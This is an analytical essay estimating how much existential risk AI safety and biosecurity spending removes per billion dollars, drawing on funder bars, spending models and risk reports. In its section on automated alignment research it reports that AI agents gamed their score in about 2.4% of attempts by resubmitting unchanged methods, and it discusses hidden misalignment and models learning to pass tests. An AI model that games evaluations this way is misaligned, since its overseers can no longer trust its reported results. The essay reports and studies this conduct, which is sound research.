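Tiers rank grants but don't show how much better one is than another. If the effect of the marginal grant falls in inverse proportion to the amount funded, funding only 55% of the old list raises the bar to 1.8 times its old level. If grants near the cut-off are all about equally good, the bar hardly moves. Karnofsky gave no public figure because the bar consisted of particular grants that his staff knew well. Several readers asked him to publish the list. Others thought people would treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation,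 although staff at a few grantees, including Rethink Priorities, volunteered to have their tiers made public.

### What funders publish now

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long published a numerical bar for global health. According to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, the foundation values a year of healthy life at $100,000 and, in most of its health programmes, aims to buy one for about $50, which sets the bar at a 2,000-fold return. The most it will pay for a grant is the value of the benefits divided by the bar. A project that would save 1,000 healthy years is worth $100 million on this scale, so the foundation would pay up to $50,000 for it.

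The health bar of $50 per healthy year converts to $1.6 billion per basis point of extinction risk, or about 0.6 basis points per billion dollars. This assumes extinction would cost each of 8 billion people an average of 40 healthy years, so removing one basis point saves an expected 32 million healthy years. It doesn't count people born later. For the funder's own work on catastrophic risks, the glossary gives only the tiers, and 5 is the lowest tier that can receive money.

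GiveWell also publishes its bar, which it set in November 2025 at 8 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness. Outsiders can therefore work out how wrong an estimate would have to be for a grant to miss the bar, which they can't do for a grant in tier 3. For example, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes a $10 million grant for contraceptives that GiveWell rates at roughly 19 times the benchmark. The grant would miss the bar only if that estimate were too high by a factor of more than about 2.4.

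Coefficient Giving is more open about its budgets for catastrophic risk, which it set out in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The foundation committed $352 million to the AI portfolio in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. The foundation mentions grants "clearly above our bar" but doesn't give a figure for that bar, and it expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. It is spending faster partly because it thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and partly because it expects other donors to start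 giving soon and wants organisations to be big enough by then to use their money.

If funders work down a ranked list of grants, more donors should lower the bar. Reid accepts this for global health, where Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. Reid writes that more funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness" of GiveWell's grants, and the foundation wants to save more lives now, while each life costs less to save.

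### The money from AI companies

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

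Little of this has reached charities yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to reducing existential risk rather than to global health or animal welfare. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projects about $40 billion a year of new American philanthropy from AI wealth, but only if both companies list. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value.

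Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to this funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted relayed an estimate that such a crash had a 10% chance of happening, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

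### An ambitious threshold

The large funders publish no number for existential risk, so an outsider has to derive one. Sempere tried some years ago for SoGive, which analyses charities, and published the results in July 2026. He worked out two limits on willingness to pay from first principles, along with a benchmark based on technical AI safety research.

The ambitious limit divides all the money available for reducing existential risk by all the risk. A short argument shows why a funder should pay at least that much. Suppose a funder spends its whole budget on reducing risk and never pays more than a price p for a basis point. Its spending can't exceed p times the number of basis points it removes, and it can't remove more than the total risk. Therefore:

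p ≥ budget ÷ total risk in basis points

Sempere put the available money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the existential risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. Dividing the midpoints, $9 billion and 1,850 basis points (bp), gives $4.9 million per basis point. Using the full ranges, he got a mean of about $5.4 million per basis point, or 185 bp per billion dollars, with a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million per basis point. He would enthusiastically fund anything that beats this threshold, because the existing budget would eliminate all existential risk if work that good could expand without limit.

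The new pledges raise the threshold price considerably. The table below keeps Sempere's midpoints and adds different shares of the $187 billion that Anthropic and its co-founders have promised. The 30% row is based on the share of Open Philanthropy's funding allocated to longtermist work by the end of 2022.

| Money for existential risk | Total | Minimum price per basis point | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
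| Sempere's midpoint | $9 billion | $4.9 million | 206 |
| Plus 10% of the pledges | $28 billion | $15 million | 67 |
| Plus 30% of the pledges | $65 billion | $35 million | 28 |
| Plus all of the pledges | $196 billion | $106 million | 9.4 |

The 30% row is the most reasonable guess, and it puts the threshold at about seven times its old level. With Sempere's range for the risk, the threshold is then between $22 million and $93 million per basis point. If Anthropic's shares lost 80% of their value, the threshold in the same row would fall to about $11 million. Even if existential risk received all the funding, as in the last row, the threshold would barely reach the bottom of the $100 million to $1 billion range that Zhang suggested in 2021.

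Like the calculation by Zhang's friend, this one includes no estimate of how much risk the spending would remove. The threshold has risen sevenfold because Anthropic's shares are valuable, but the cost of removing a basis point may not have changed. If the cheapest basis point costs $500 million, a funder should pay that rather than leave the money unspent.

### The loosest threshold

Sempere meant his other limit for rejecting projects quickly. He imagined a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers existential risk from 100% to zero. He considered this the most humanity could manage against a threat such as misaligned AI, which is less clear-cut than an approaching asteroid. The geometric midpoints are about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000, which multiply to roughly $32 trillion. Spread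 over 10,000 basis points, that is about $3 billion per basis point, or 0.3 bp per billion. His range is $400 million to $23 billion per basis point.

A project that costs more than this per basis point couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it. Sempere concedes that the limit doesn't strictly apply to a small group of donors, who might value the future more than humanity as a whole does, but he treats exceeding it as a strong warning of gross inefficiency.

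The limit is less firm than it looks because it assumes a starting risk of 100%. If the same $32 trillion removed a risk of 18.5%, the midpoint of Sempere's own range, each basis point would cost $17 billion. His limit of $3 billion therefore assumes that humanity would mobilise far less against a smaller risk. Cotra's floor of $20 billion is more than six times the published limit but close to the recalculated one.

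Sempere's two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, and most answers to Zhang's question, including those of Habryka, Skade and Kiely, lie between them. Even a funder who completely trusted both thresholds would need another way to judge nearly every realistic proposal.

### What a bar reveals

If a funder ranks grants and funds them in order until the money runs out, the same applicants receive grants even if every estimate is 100 times too high. Open Philanthropy's 2023 method has this property, so we can tell from its decisions which grants its staff preferred, but not whether they thought a tier-4 grant removed 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars or 0.001.

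A donor who picks AI safety over bed nets for the sake of people alive today must expect the money to remove more than 0.25 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to Coefficient Giving, which funds both AI safety and global health, because the foundation deliberately avoids holding all its money to one standard. It gives a substantial share to each of several worldviews (sets of moral and factual assumptions) that it finds plausible. Cotra said that most reasonable ways of comparing these worldviews directly would send all the money to the longtermist one. The foundation's continued health grants are therefore weak evidence that it thinks its marginal AI grant is only about as good as its marginal health grant.

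Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, is the main limit on its impact. A funder in that position may sensibly choose a large grant that needs little attention over a small one that removes more risk per dollar, in which case even its ranking of grants no longer follows basis points per dollar.

Karnofsky thought the foundation would ideally estimate the value per dollar of each grant, including grants it hadn't yet found. He had tried this and had seen others try, but the results never convinced him enough to overrule informal judgment. He thought the approach might work with far more time than anyone had given it, but he preferred to spend that time finding and assessing grants.

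## Models of AI safety spending

Other people have estimated the value per dollar of AI safety work despite Karnofsky's doubts. Some divide the whole field's effect on risk by its cost, some start from one researcher or one training course, and economists start from a country's income. All of these models depend on how much risk the work removes, which nobody has measured.

### The field's effect divided by its cost

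Sempere wanted a benchmark for judging other projects. If a project removes less risk per dollar than ordinary technical AI safety research, a donor may as well fund the research. His example was MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. He first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, but its returns diminish steeply and it spends only about an hour on each grant.

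His model gives the average cost of the risk that the field has removed so far:

cost per basis point = people × yearly cost per person × years worked ÷ basis points removed

| Input | Sempere's range | His reason | SoGive's suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed | 1 to 200 bp | More than negligible, but definitely below 5% | Could be higher |
| People in AI safety | 300 to 10,000 | A 2022 count of 100 to 800, later growth, and relevant research under other names | Could be lower |
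| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 to $150,000 | None given | Could be higher |
| Years worked so far | 3 to 7 | None given | Could be much lower |

These ranges give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or 0.8 to 556 bp per billion dollars. The median is about $27 million, or 37 bp per billion. Most of the spread comes from the range for risk removed, which varies by a factor of 200 and was chosen by Sempere on judgment alone. Headcount varies by a factor of 33, and pay and years each vary by a factor of a little over 2.

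Three of SoGive's four suspicions would lower the cost of safety work per basis point, and the fourth, higher pay, would raise it. If every input is off by a factor of two in the direction SoGive suspects, the median cost falls to about $7 million per basis point, or about 150 basis points per billion dollars.

The mean cost is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to have removed 200, 20 or 0.001 basis points of risk. The cost per basis point is then $5 million, $50 million or $1 trillion, so the median is $50 million and the mean is about $333 billion. Nearly all of the mean comes from the case in which the money removed almost no risk.

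Sempere's simulation has the same problem, but worse. He recommends beta distributions for probabilities, and one fitted to his range of 0.01% to 2% puts so much weight near zero that the true mean cost is infinite. A simulation still produces a finite mean, but it depends on the few smallest values drawn. A funder with a fixed sum to spend should instead average the risk removed per dollar, because near-zero values then add almost nothing. Calculated this way, Sempere's mean is 136 basis points per billion dollars.

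### One researcher or one course at a time

The microdoom post gave 49, 286 or 10 microdooms per career, depending on the model, but did not estimate what a career costs. If a career is ten years of work and costs $1 million, those figures equal 490, 2,860 and 100 bp per billion. The highest figure depends on the assumption that the field has already removed five times as much risk as Sempere's upper limit.

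That model also assumes that 10% of the people produce 90% of the impact. The mean is then 286 microdooms averted per person, but someone at the median averts only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. A typical grant to one researcher would therefore achieve about a ninth of the average. In the logarithmic model, one more career averts 49 microdooms if the field has 350 people, but 16 if it has 1,100.

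*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has a low case and a median case. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk. In the median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years for a 50% chance of a 5% reduction. If these reductions are percentage points and a researcher costs $100,000 a year, the low case gives 0.05 basis points per billion dollars and the median case gives 200.

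*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divides the field's chance of averting disaster by its headcount. A commenter objected that one more person adds less than this average and suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk.

Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, used a rule of this kind to decide on a career in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem assumed that each doubling removes 5% of the risk, after finding a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%. A student who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AI matches humans at most work, which Hazem counted as 1.7 years at the field's average productivity. The whole field would put in roughly 15,000 such years. Hazem also assumed that 30% of the student's work would not have been done otherwise.

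The answer was $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities over the career. At Hazem's $4,000 per life and with 90 billion present and future people at stake, that equals 0.038 microdooms. If the student costs $100,000 a year, the rate is about 1 basis point per billion dollars.

Hazem had used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and credited it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group replied that its published figure was 25%, which multiplies the result by 33. Hazem couldn't say where the 0.75% came from, blamed the error on not checking sources that an AI model had found, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

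| Model | Main assumption | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, median | The field has removed 1 to 200 bp | 37 |
| Microdoom post, logarithmic | 350 people in the field | 490 |
| Microdoom post, logarithmic | 1,100 people in the field | 160 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low | 200,000 years of work remove 1 bp | 0.05 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, median | 12,500 years of work remove 250 bp | 200 |
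| Hazem, as published | 0.75% risk, of which each doubling removes 5% | 1 |
| Hazem, corrected | 25% risk, of which each doubling removes 5% | 35 |

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned models that measure a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of technical safety research weighted for quality, instead of estimating how much it reduces risk. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the Atlas Fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, plus a workshop and a social event at a major machine learning conference. In the tentative results, the programmes for professionals compared well with paying for research directly.

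These results depend mainly on the weighting. One reader asked why funding a research scientist for five years should count as 87 research years and a PhD student as 8. Another assumed that $30,000 of training produces a researcher with ten adjusted years of work ahead. That gives 333 research years per million dollars, which the reader found close to the Center's estimate for the undergraduate course.

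Converting research years into risk reduction requires a model like Sempere's. At his median cost and about $100,000 per year of work, removing one basis point takes roughly 260 years of work. The training course, at 333 research years per million dollars, would then remove about 1,280 bp per billion, more than Ord's entire 10% risk from AI. Spending a billion dollars this way would also mean adding 33,000 researchers, about 30 times the present field. The course may well be cost-effective at its actual size, but its rate is very weak evidence of how much risk the next billion would remove.

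### How much of GDP to spend

Jones asks what share of national income a country should spend on AI risk. His formula for the remaining risk can be written as:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could eliminate, and G is total spending measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the eliminable risk that one year of GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk after ten years, with φ and ξ both at 0.5. Spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Because he has no data on effectiveness, he lets ξ range from 0 to 0.99 and φ from 0 to 1.

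| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimal share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Less effective spending, ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| More effective spending, ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Less risk can be eliminated, φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| More risk can be eliminated, φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

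The optimal share of GDP to spend first rises with the effectiveness of spending and then falls, because a small amount of very effective spending removes most of the risk. Across 10 million simulations with random inputs, the optimal share averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

These shares are too high by Jones's own values. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the recommended programme costs four times its benefit. The equation in this March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost, which appears to cause the error.

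Counting all ten years reduces the optimal share to zero in every row of the table. At the baseline risk, spending is then worthwhile only if a year of GDP would remove more than about 80% of the eliminable risk. Jones's main finding, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, depends on the same equation. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, the corrected optimal share returns to about 16%.

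The correction is not an argument against today's much smaller budgets. Jones's baseline implies that the first billion dollars removes 0.0012 bp, which is less than the 0.003 bp needed to justify the spending at American values of life and about 30,000 times less than Sempere's median. The gap with Sempere is so large partly because each billion in Jones's formula removes the same tiny share of the eliminable risk that remains, while in the safety field's models early money removes far more risk than later money.

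Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures spending in computing power instead of dollars. In Gan's scenario, an AI company starts by using 50% of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The company goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety, which takes away about two months of their services, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Early safety work reduces risk more than later work in this model, because what researchers learn reduces every later danger.

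Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgments, so they aren't evidence that safety research works this well. They illustrate how much could depend on resources that no philanthropist controls.

### The inputs in 2026

Hazem cites a September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 other full-time staff in AI safety, with technical staff growing by 21% a year. That is well within Sempere's range. Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026, or roughly $750,000 for each of perhaps 1,300 people. Some of it will pay for computing power or for work in later years, but a model that multiplies headcount by salaries of $70,000 to $150,000 now underestimates what the field spends.

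More spending also lowers the value of the next billion dollars. Coefficient Giving's AI budgets for 2024 to 2026 total about $1.5 billion, so $3 billion is a reasonable guess for all philanthropic spending on AI safety to date. The table applies Hazem's figure of 5% per doubling of spending to a 10% risk.

| Spent so far | Share of risk removed by the next billion | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|
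| $1 billion | 5% | 50 |
| $3 billion | 2.1% | 21 |
| $10 billion | 0.7% | 7 |
| $30 billion | 0.24% | 2.4 |

The same reasoning shrinks Sempere's estimate even more. If the field's first $800 million removed 34 bp, roughly his median case, and every doubling of spending after the first $10 million removed an equal amount, then each doubling removed 5.4 bp. Going from $3 billion to $4 billion is 0.415 of a doubling, so it would remove about 2 bp. Per dollar, that is about a twentieth of the average over the first $800 million.

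Cheaper research has the opposite effect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked its score on safety tests and tried again. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

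For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems the humans tackled. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training chips, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

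If all safety work became 37.5 times cheaper, the next billion after $3 billion would remove about 175 bp under Hazem's rule, instead of 21. If only half of the work became that much cheaper, the total cost would fall to 51% of its original level, and the next billion would remove about 36 bp.

The smaller gain is more realistic for now. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can already measure, and warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. Testing for dangerous behaviour that appears only during days of independent work would also take much longer than a 30-minute training run. The agents cheated in about 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

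### Whether past spending has lowered risk

Sempere suggests studying smaller effects, since there is no second world to compare with ours. One could, for example, compare applicants who narrowly won a place on a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. This could show whether a programme creates researchers, but not whether those researchers reduce risk. Few organisations in the field have run randomised tests of their own impact. Sempere concluded from unpublished research that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't have a great track record.

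The safety of current AI models offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment (pursuing goals the developers didn't intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in most remaining cases. Safety research could be responsible for good alignment or safeguards, but not for a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

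Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

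If they are right, safety spending explains little of the low risk in 2026, and the risk may not stay low. METR, which had much wider access to Anthropic's data, also judged catastrophic risk to be low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

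This is weak evidence that the money failed. Safety research is meant to help when models become dangerous, so it could have little effect on present risk and still prevent a later catastrophe. Some of its results can be measured. When Chen and colleagues had one Claude model produce alignment training data for an early version of a stronger one, the stronger model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But it is hard to infer risk from such scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may teach models only to do well on the tests, and calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent".

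Safety funding also pays for outside investigators. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. At Sempere's median rate, that grant would have to remove 1.3 basis points of existential risk to match the field's average. Nobody can tell whether Redwood's investigation removed one basis point or a thousandth of one.

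### The chance that safety work raises risk

Sempere's range for risk removed starts above zero because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless and counts only its benefits. He doubts that the safety community as a whole has done more good than harm. People from the rationality community, which is closely tied to AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators who cared less about safety. Warnings that AI could become extremely powerful may also have attracted people who wanted that power.

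In reply to Hazem, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He also suspected that work on current models displaces research that would matter more for AI far smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, thought it was hard for safety work even to avoid doing net harm, because useless research takes up attention and exaggerated claims of progress create false hope.

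Hazem proposed adding a 10% chance that safety work is harmful, in which case each doubling of effort raises the risk by 10% instead of lowering it by 10%. This reduces the expected benefit only from 10% to 8% per doubling. The result is much worse if the harm is larger than the benefit. For example, an 80% chance that the field removed 25 bp is worth 20 bp in expectation, and a 20% chance that it added 100 bp cancels that. Both effects are well within the range that Sempere allows.

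One reply, which Sempere suggests, is that even if safety work once did harm by drawing attention to AI, that harm may already be done. This is convincing as far as attention goes, because Anthropic is worth over a trillion dollars and another safety grant will hardly alert anyone to the value of AI. A funder can therefore reasonably ignore that harm when estimating the effect of the next billion dollars. The harm still counts when judging whether past spending lowered risk, so there may be good opportunities now even if the overall record is poor.

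The reply doesn't cover the other kinds of harm. New safety techniques can still make models easier to sell, and encouraging results can make companies overconfident. Sempere suggests favouring work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Automated alignment research is harder to classify because the agents that Chen and colleagues built search for better training methods, and a company could use similar agents to make models more capable.

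## Models of biosecurity spending

People who model biosecurity spending can start from historical records of epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological attacks, while AI safety has no comparable records. But none of those events came close to ending humanity, and extrapolating from thousands or millions of deaths to extinction takes guesswork. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried three ways of doing this in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which Thorstad describes as the most-cited discussion of existential risk from biology. They asked whether biosecurity money does more good by preventing extinction or smaller attacks, and offered their numbers only as orders of magnitude.

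### Three estimates of the risk

The highest figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median estimates were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered these answers subjective and unreliable, because nobody had tested the participants' judgment beforehand or corrected for who chose to respond.

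A second estimate starts from laboratory accidents. The firm Gryphon Scientific assessed American research on pathogens that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect, and put the yearly chance of an accident starting a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four because they assumed the United States does a quarter of such research. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The result is an existential risk of 1.6 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−7 a year.

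The paper also extrapolates from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the odds of an event fall by a constant factor with every tenfold rise in deaths. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that large cause extinction, the risk is 1.4 × 10^−6 a year. By the same method, 1 in 10,000 wars would kill that many people, and a new war starts about every two years. The paper assumes that biological weapons would be responsible for the death toll in a tenth of those wars, and that a tenth of these would end in extinction, which gives a risk of 5 × 10^−7 a year. Both calculations extend the power law far beyond the deadliest event in the data.

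The table converts each estimate to bp per billion, using the paper's assumption that $250 billion removes 1% of the risk over a century.

| Basis of the estimate | Risk over a century | Basis points at stake | bp per billion | Paper's cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 2% | 200 | 0.008 | $0.125 |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% | 5 | 0.0002 | $5 |
| Terrorism | 0.014% | 1.4 | 5.6 × 10^−5 | $18 |
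| Laboratories, high | 0.008% | 0.8 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | $31 |
| War | 0.005% | 0.5 | 2 × 10^−5 | $50 |
| Laboratories, low | 0.00016% | 0.016 | 6.4 × 10^−7 | $1,600 |

Every row assumes that a billion dollars removes the same share of the risk, 0.004%, so the 12,500-fold difference between the top and bottom results comes entirely from the risk estimates. The laboratory and power-law figures are low by design. They project past rates forward, which leaves out the possibility that new technology will let many more people build biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard that possibility as the main source of future risk.

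The costs per life-year look tiny because they include future generations. The paper assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounds the total to 10^16 life-years. For the survey's 2%, the calculation is:

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

Discounting future benefits by 5% a year raises the cost per year of life saved to between $1,300 and $52,000 using the survey of conference participants, and to between $330,000 and $16 million using the laboratory estimate. Rich countries typically pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. A government that discounts at this rate should therefore fund the programme if the survey is right, but not if the laboratory estimate is.

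The paper mainly compares preventing extinction with preventing smaller attacks. Under the same programme, preventing a disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people once a century costs at least $250,000 per life-year. That is over 100 times as much as preventing extinction, even on the lowest estimate of extinction risk. This ratio doesn't depend on the programme's $250 billion cost, since a cheaper programme with the same effects would lower both costs in proportion.

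### Where the $250 billion and the 1% come from

The World Bank estimated that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards, and that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the cost over a century, assuming that the systems would cost less to maintain than to build but would need occasional upgrades. Their total was about $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, a billion dollars would fund these systems for about five months.

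"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" assumes that better health systems would reduce the risk from ordinary attacks by 20%, the same as for pandemics, but would reduce existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medicine. This reasoning is sensible, but the 1% is an assumption. If the 20% reduction also applied to extinction risk, the estimate based on the survey would be 0.16 bp per billion dollars instead of 0.008.

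Later estimates have reused Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% figure. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, credited the figure to them but assumed that $1 billion a year would remove 1% of all extinction risk, from any source. This is the same proportional reduction in a wider risk, for two-fifths of the money. Lewis put total extinction risk at 1% a century, so his assumption implies a reduction of 0.01 bp per billion dollars. His simulation put the average cost at $9,200 per year of life saved among people alive today, which is worse than the best global health charities but better than much healthcare in rich countries. Lifland's unadjusted $104,000 per life also rests on Millett and Snyder-Beattie, so his result and Lewis's are not independent evidence of how much risk spending removes.

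### Why the results fall below every funding bar

Even the survey's result, 0.008 bp per billion, is about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's conservative floor and less than a two-hundredth of the median bar from 2021. The result is low mostly because the programme is so different from anything a philanthropist would fund. Upgrading every clinic and veterinary service would prevent many ordinary pandemics, but the conversion to bp per billion treats the programme's entire cost as spending on extinction risk. The result is also an average across $250 billion of spending rather than a marginal figure.

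The next billion dollars could remove much more risk than the average billion. As a rough calculation, suppose the world has spent $1 billion on defences against the worst pathogens, and returns are logarithmic, so that raising the total to $251 billion removes the 1%. That is about eight doublings, each of which removes 0.125% of the risk, and the next billion pays for the first. With a 2% risk, it removes 0.25 bp, about 31 times the average rate. If the full programme removed 10% of the risk instead of a cautious 1%, the next billion would remove 2.5 bp and pass the median bar. The logarithmic returns and the 10% are both guesses, but neither is extravagant. Even with both, the laboratory estimate would stay below the bar, because it puts the whole century's risk at 0.8 bp at most.

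Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected cheaper options to exist. In 2017 the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. Its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Matching that budget for a century would cost $7.7 billion. If a larger office removed the same 1% of a 2% risk, it would reduce risk by 0.26 bp per billion dollars. They also recommended more research on the size of the risks before anyone spent large sums based on their estimates.

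### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad objects to the 10^16 life-years. That figure assumes that if humanity avoids a biological catastrophe, it will also avoid every other one for more than a million years. Many people who worry about biology put total existential risk near 20% a century. If it stays that high, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries, and preventing one catastrophe saves far less. Thorstad gives the gain from cutting biological risk by 1% in this century alone as:

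extra life-years = 10^12 × 0.01 × b ÷ r

Here b is this century's biological risk, r is the total risk in each century, and 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century with 10 billion people. If b is 2% and r is 20%, the programme adds a billion life-years at $250 each, 2,000 times the published cost.

| Basis of the estimate | Published cost per life-year | With a total risk of 20% a century | With a total risk of 1% a century |
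|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | Not possible with a 2% biological risk |
| Laboratories | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The first row has $10,000 where Thorstad's table has $1,000, because that table misprints the survey's 0.05% as 0.5%. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, and every figure in the last two columns is higher.

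The criticism doesn't change the bp removed per billion dollars. The programme still removes 2 bp of this century's biological risk, but removing each basis point protects a much shorter future. The criticism therefore matters a great deal to a donor comparing biosecurity with bed nets for the sake of future generations, but hardly at all to one comparing biosecurity with AI safety.

Grilo replied that most of the value of reducing existential risk comes from futures in which the danger is temporary. He imagined a total risk of 10% a century for three centuries, followed by a long future with almost none. Cutting biological risk in the first century from 1% to 0.99%, a 1 bp reduction, then lowers the total risk over the three centuries from 27.1000% to 27.0919%, or by 0.81 bp. Most of the first-century reduction therefore carries over to the chance of reaching that long future.

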